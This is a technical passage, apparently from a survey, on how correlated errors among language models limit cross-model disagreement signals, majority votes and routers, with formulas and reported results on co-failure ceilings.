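Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a warning signal from such comparisons at MIT. The model under test writes $n$ answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and each of $m$ other models also writes $n$ answers. A similarity function $s$ compares the meanings of two answers and gives 1 if they match. The model's disagreement with itself is

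$$D_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j),$$

and its total disagreement compares its answers with those of the other models, where $r^{(i)}_j$ is answer $j$ from model $i$:

$$D_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r^{(i)}_j).$$

Cross-model disagreement is $D_{\text{total}} - D_{\text{self}}$, the part that doesn't come from variation in the model's own answers. In the treaty example, suppose model A answers 1912 in every sample, while three of four other models always answer 1913 and the fourth always answers 1912. If $s$ is 1 when two answers give the same year and 0 otherwise, A's self-disagreement is 0 and its total disagreement is 0.75.

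Hamidieh and colleagues ran their main tests on ten tasks, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for the wrong answers than for the correct ones. Total disagreement had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 0.13 on German-to-English translation.

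A system can also use the signal to decide when to abstain. The table shows average accuracy when the models answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest disagreement:

| Dataset | Self-disagreement | Cross-model disagreement | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| CoQA | 96.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GSM8K | 54.8% | 54.0% | 54.2% |
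| TruthfulQA | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |

Total disagreement helped on the first three datasets but not on the last two. On SimpleQA's factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Claude's score was still a weak guide.

Comparison models that are copies of one model would repeat its mistakes, and much weaker ones would disagree with correct answers. In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh said that using models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches.

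Cross-model disagreement was most informative on datasets where the models got the same questions right. Its AUROC rose with that overlap (correlation 0.72) and fell as the oracle's lead over the best single model grew (correlation −0.72). When models have different strengths, a model that is right often disagrees with several that are wrong, so disagreement also flags correct answers as errors. The signal therefore works best where choosing between models would improve results least. It also suits tasks with a single correct answer better than tasks like summarization, where two good outputs can differ.

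*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a version in which the second model reads the first model's answer instead of writing its own. The score is the second model's perplexity on that answer, which is high when the model gives the answer's tokens low probabilities. Computing the score requires the second model's token probabilities.

### When two models accept the same error

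Disagreement can expose an error only if the other model doesn't make it too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether written claims are true. If the models wrongly accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

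$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims, so disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.28, both accept 2.3%, and disagreement exposes only 53%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets, mostly using probes that read each model's hidden state. Disagreement between models revealed only about two fifths of the better probe's errors. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the accuracy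 of the two models matters more than whether they come from different families.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must share an error. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim in ten, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check detects those six shared errors but misses the other four, where at least one model rejected the true claim and so looks consistent.

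On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove a lower bound of 2% to 11% on this share. A classifier trained to find these shared errors reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

Shared errors are common across the industry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

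Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture. Better models make fewer errors, but another good model is less likely to catch the remaining ones. When the researchers used single models to grade others, each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistake.

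Ding found the same overlap between companies in a small test on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of those (71%, against 38% expected by chance). The results for GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were similar. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer on six of their 12 shared errors, too few to rule out chance. Both companies' models usually gave these wrong answers with high sampling agreement, so a system that required two confident models to agree would have accepted them. All four models missed the same six questions, although at least one of the six may have a faulty answer key.

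### What a vote of correlated models is worth

Shared errors also limit what a majority vote can gain from more models. Let $X_i$ be 1 if model $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, and suppose each of $N$ models is right with probability $p$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. Each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs has covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The share of models that are right, $\bar X$, therefore has variance

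$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{N p(1-p) + N(N-1)\rho\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If $N$ models are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the variance of the fraction that are right falls towards zero as $N$ grows, so the majority is almost always right when $p$ is above one half. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that with a positive correlation $\rho$ between models, the variance falls only to $p(1-p)\rho$.

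The effective number of voters is the number of independent models that would give the same variance:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

It can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many models vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports agreement and shared errors among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

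| Dataset (1,000 items each) | Effective voters | Vote of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between the nine models was 0.391, so even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Any five of the nine were equivalent to 1.96 on average. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent models with the same error rates would have scored about 94%, 22 points more than the real panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by a statistical model of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel's score and the estimate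 for independent models. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that most annotators didn't choose.

If a pool includes five versions of one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, together they are worth 1.09 independent votes but cast five, which is enough to outvote four models from other companies. *Hidden Clones* (2026) instead takes a vote within each model family and then gives each family one vote. This helps when the families differ in size and each is right more often than not.

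Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that under a standard model of correlated errors no way of combining the votes removes the remaining error. They consider true-or-false questions and models of equal accuracy $\alpha$. Each model errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and every pair of hidden scores has correlation $\rho$. With unlimited models, the best possible rule is still wrong with probability

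$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, that is 11.7%. If errors were independent, the best group of a given size would simply contain the most accurate models. With correlated errors, Turkmen and colleagues did better on three datasets by adding models one at a time according to how much new information each brought.

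The number of votes needed can also depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on four yes-or-no screening tasks. Setting the approval threshold by how serious each mistake is, while still assuming independent errors, cut a scaled measure of loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50, a reduction of 12.9%. Modelling the correlation between errors as well increased the reduction only to 15.7%.

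*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but unequal ability probably also contributed. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%, and the vote weighted them all equally. The 98.4% is also slightly below what random guessing would give, since the questions had four options and 15 models guessing independently would include a right answer $1 - 0.75^{15}$ = 98.7% of the time.

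### The co-failure ceiling

Routers, cascades and votes all return an answer that some model in the pool gave. If every model is wrong, the returned answer is wrong too, so accuracy can't exceed

$$1-\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the co-failure rate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this fact to bound the possible gain. If the best single model has accuracy $a$, no selection method can beat it by more than $(1-\beta) - a$, which is the share of queries that the best model gets wrong and some other model gets right. The ceiling doesn't apply to systems that can produce an answer no member gave, such as those that combine models token by token.

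Chen measured co-failure with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Task | Models | Questions | Best single model | Ceiling | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 (7.9%) |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 |

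The interval for the 5.2% is 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen then removed the options from GPQA questions and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%). Among the models and questions common to both formats, average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without them.

Random guessing can explain much of the difference, since a pool of 52 models choosing among four options will nearly always include a correct guess. The multiple-choice pool was also larger, which by itself lowers the co-failure rate. Five language models graded the written answers by majority vote. The co-failure rate was 24.1% when an answer counted as correct only if all five judges accepted it, 3.8% when one judge was enough, and above zero under every rule.

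Chen also tested whether routers could reach the ceiling, using 15 models on a mix of mathematics, science and general questions. The best model scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%, a gap of 4.4 points.

| Router | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Simple classifier using the question's words and subject | 9% |
| Separate, stronger predictor of each model's success | −9% |
| Classifier that names the best model directly | −127% |
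| GPT-5-mini, given a summary of each model's strengths | 0% |

GPT-5-mini sent every question to the best single model. The interval around the 9% result runs from −67% to 50%, which is too wide to distinguish a useless router from a moderately good one. With only 480 questions and a small gap, there was little to learn from, but the results are consistent with those of the larger router benchmarks.

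Majority voting did worse than routing when the models were unequal. Across all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, it scored on average 2 points below the group's best model on the mixture and 10 points below on MMLU-Pro.

Combining different models can help when they are about equally accurate. Chen took six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared three answers from different models with three samples from the best one. The error correlation was 0.42 between models and 0.80 between samples of one model, so three answers were worth about 1.6 independent votes when they came from different models and 1.15 when they came from the same one. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 points on average, and by 1.0 to 5.0 points in each of 60 ways of splitting the samples. On MATH-500, its 2.0-point gain was not statistically significant.

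*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also found that diversity helps among models of equal ability. It compared 200 groups chosen for diversity with groups of similar capability on ten benchmarks. The diverse groups, answering by majority vote, gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine, but most of the gains were small. On MMLU-Pro, they gave 0.9 more correct answers per 100 questions. On the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, because they more often failed to reach a majority.

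### Pairwise correlation and the co-failure rate

Operators often judge a pool by the average correlation between pairs of models, but this doesn't determine the co-failure rate. Chen proves it with two imaginary pools of three models. The table shows how often a given number of models is wrong:

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 25% | 0% |
| One wrong | 0% | 75% |
| Two wrong | 75% | 0% |
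| All three wrong | 0% | 25% |

If the errors are spread evenly among the models, each model in both pools is wrong half the time, and any two models in the same pool are wrong together a quarter of the time. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and each pool has three effective voters. Yet the ceiling is 100% for pool 1 and 75% for pool 2, and on questions with two options, a majority vote would score 25% in pool 1 and 75% in pool 2.

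Real pools differ from what pairwise correlations predict because some questions defeat every model. Suppose a share $\pi$ of questions is impossible for the whole pool, and on the rest each of $m$ models errs independently with probability $\alpha_0$. The co-failure rate is then

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^m.$$

With $\pi$ at 5% and $\alpha_0$ at 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions, ten models all fail on 5.0%, and adding more models barely lowers the rate. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations would instead predict that the rate keeps falling towards zero. On MATH-500, such a model predicted a rate of 2.1%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of models and grew worse as Chen enlarged the pool.

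### Measuring co-failure before building a system

An operator can measure the co-failure rate by giving every model in the pool the same sample of graded questions and counting those that all of them get wrong. Chen computes an exact confidence interval for this rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, then uses the lower end of the interval to find the largest gain that the data still allow.

On Chen's mixture, all 15 models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, with a lower confidence limit of 1.9%, so the ceiling on accuracy is at most 98.1%. The best model scored 92.3%. Ignoring the uncertainty in that score, no router, cascade or vote over those models can be expected to gain more than 5.8 points. If a gain of that size wouldn't justify running the extra models, the operator can drop the project before training anything. A higher bound doesn't show that the project will succeed,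 as the results of the four routers illustrate.

The calculation is free if graded results already exist. Otherwise the operator has to run every model in the pool, which cost Chen about $111 for the large mathematics and multiple-choice GPQA measurements.

Questions that every model misses are worth checking by hand. Of the five such questions in the Colombian test, one was about a resolution whose text the models hadn't received, and another depended on a contested legal doctrine. Grading software can also be wrong. An early version of Chen's grader, which looked for the first letter of an answer, misjudged the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick by 26 points.

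The test questions should also have the same format as the real queries. An operator whose users ask open questions would have concluded from multiple-choice GPQA that the models never all fail on the same question, and then found that they all fail on around 13% of open questions.
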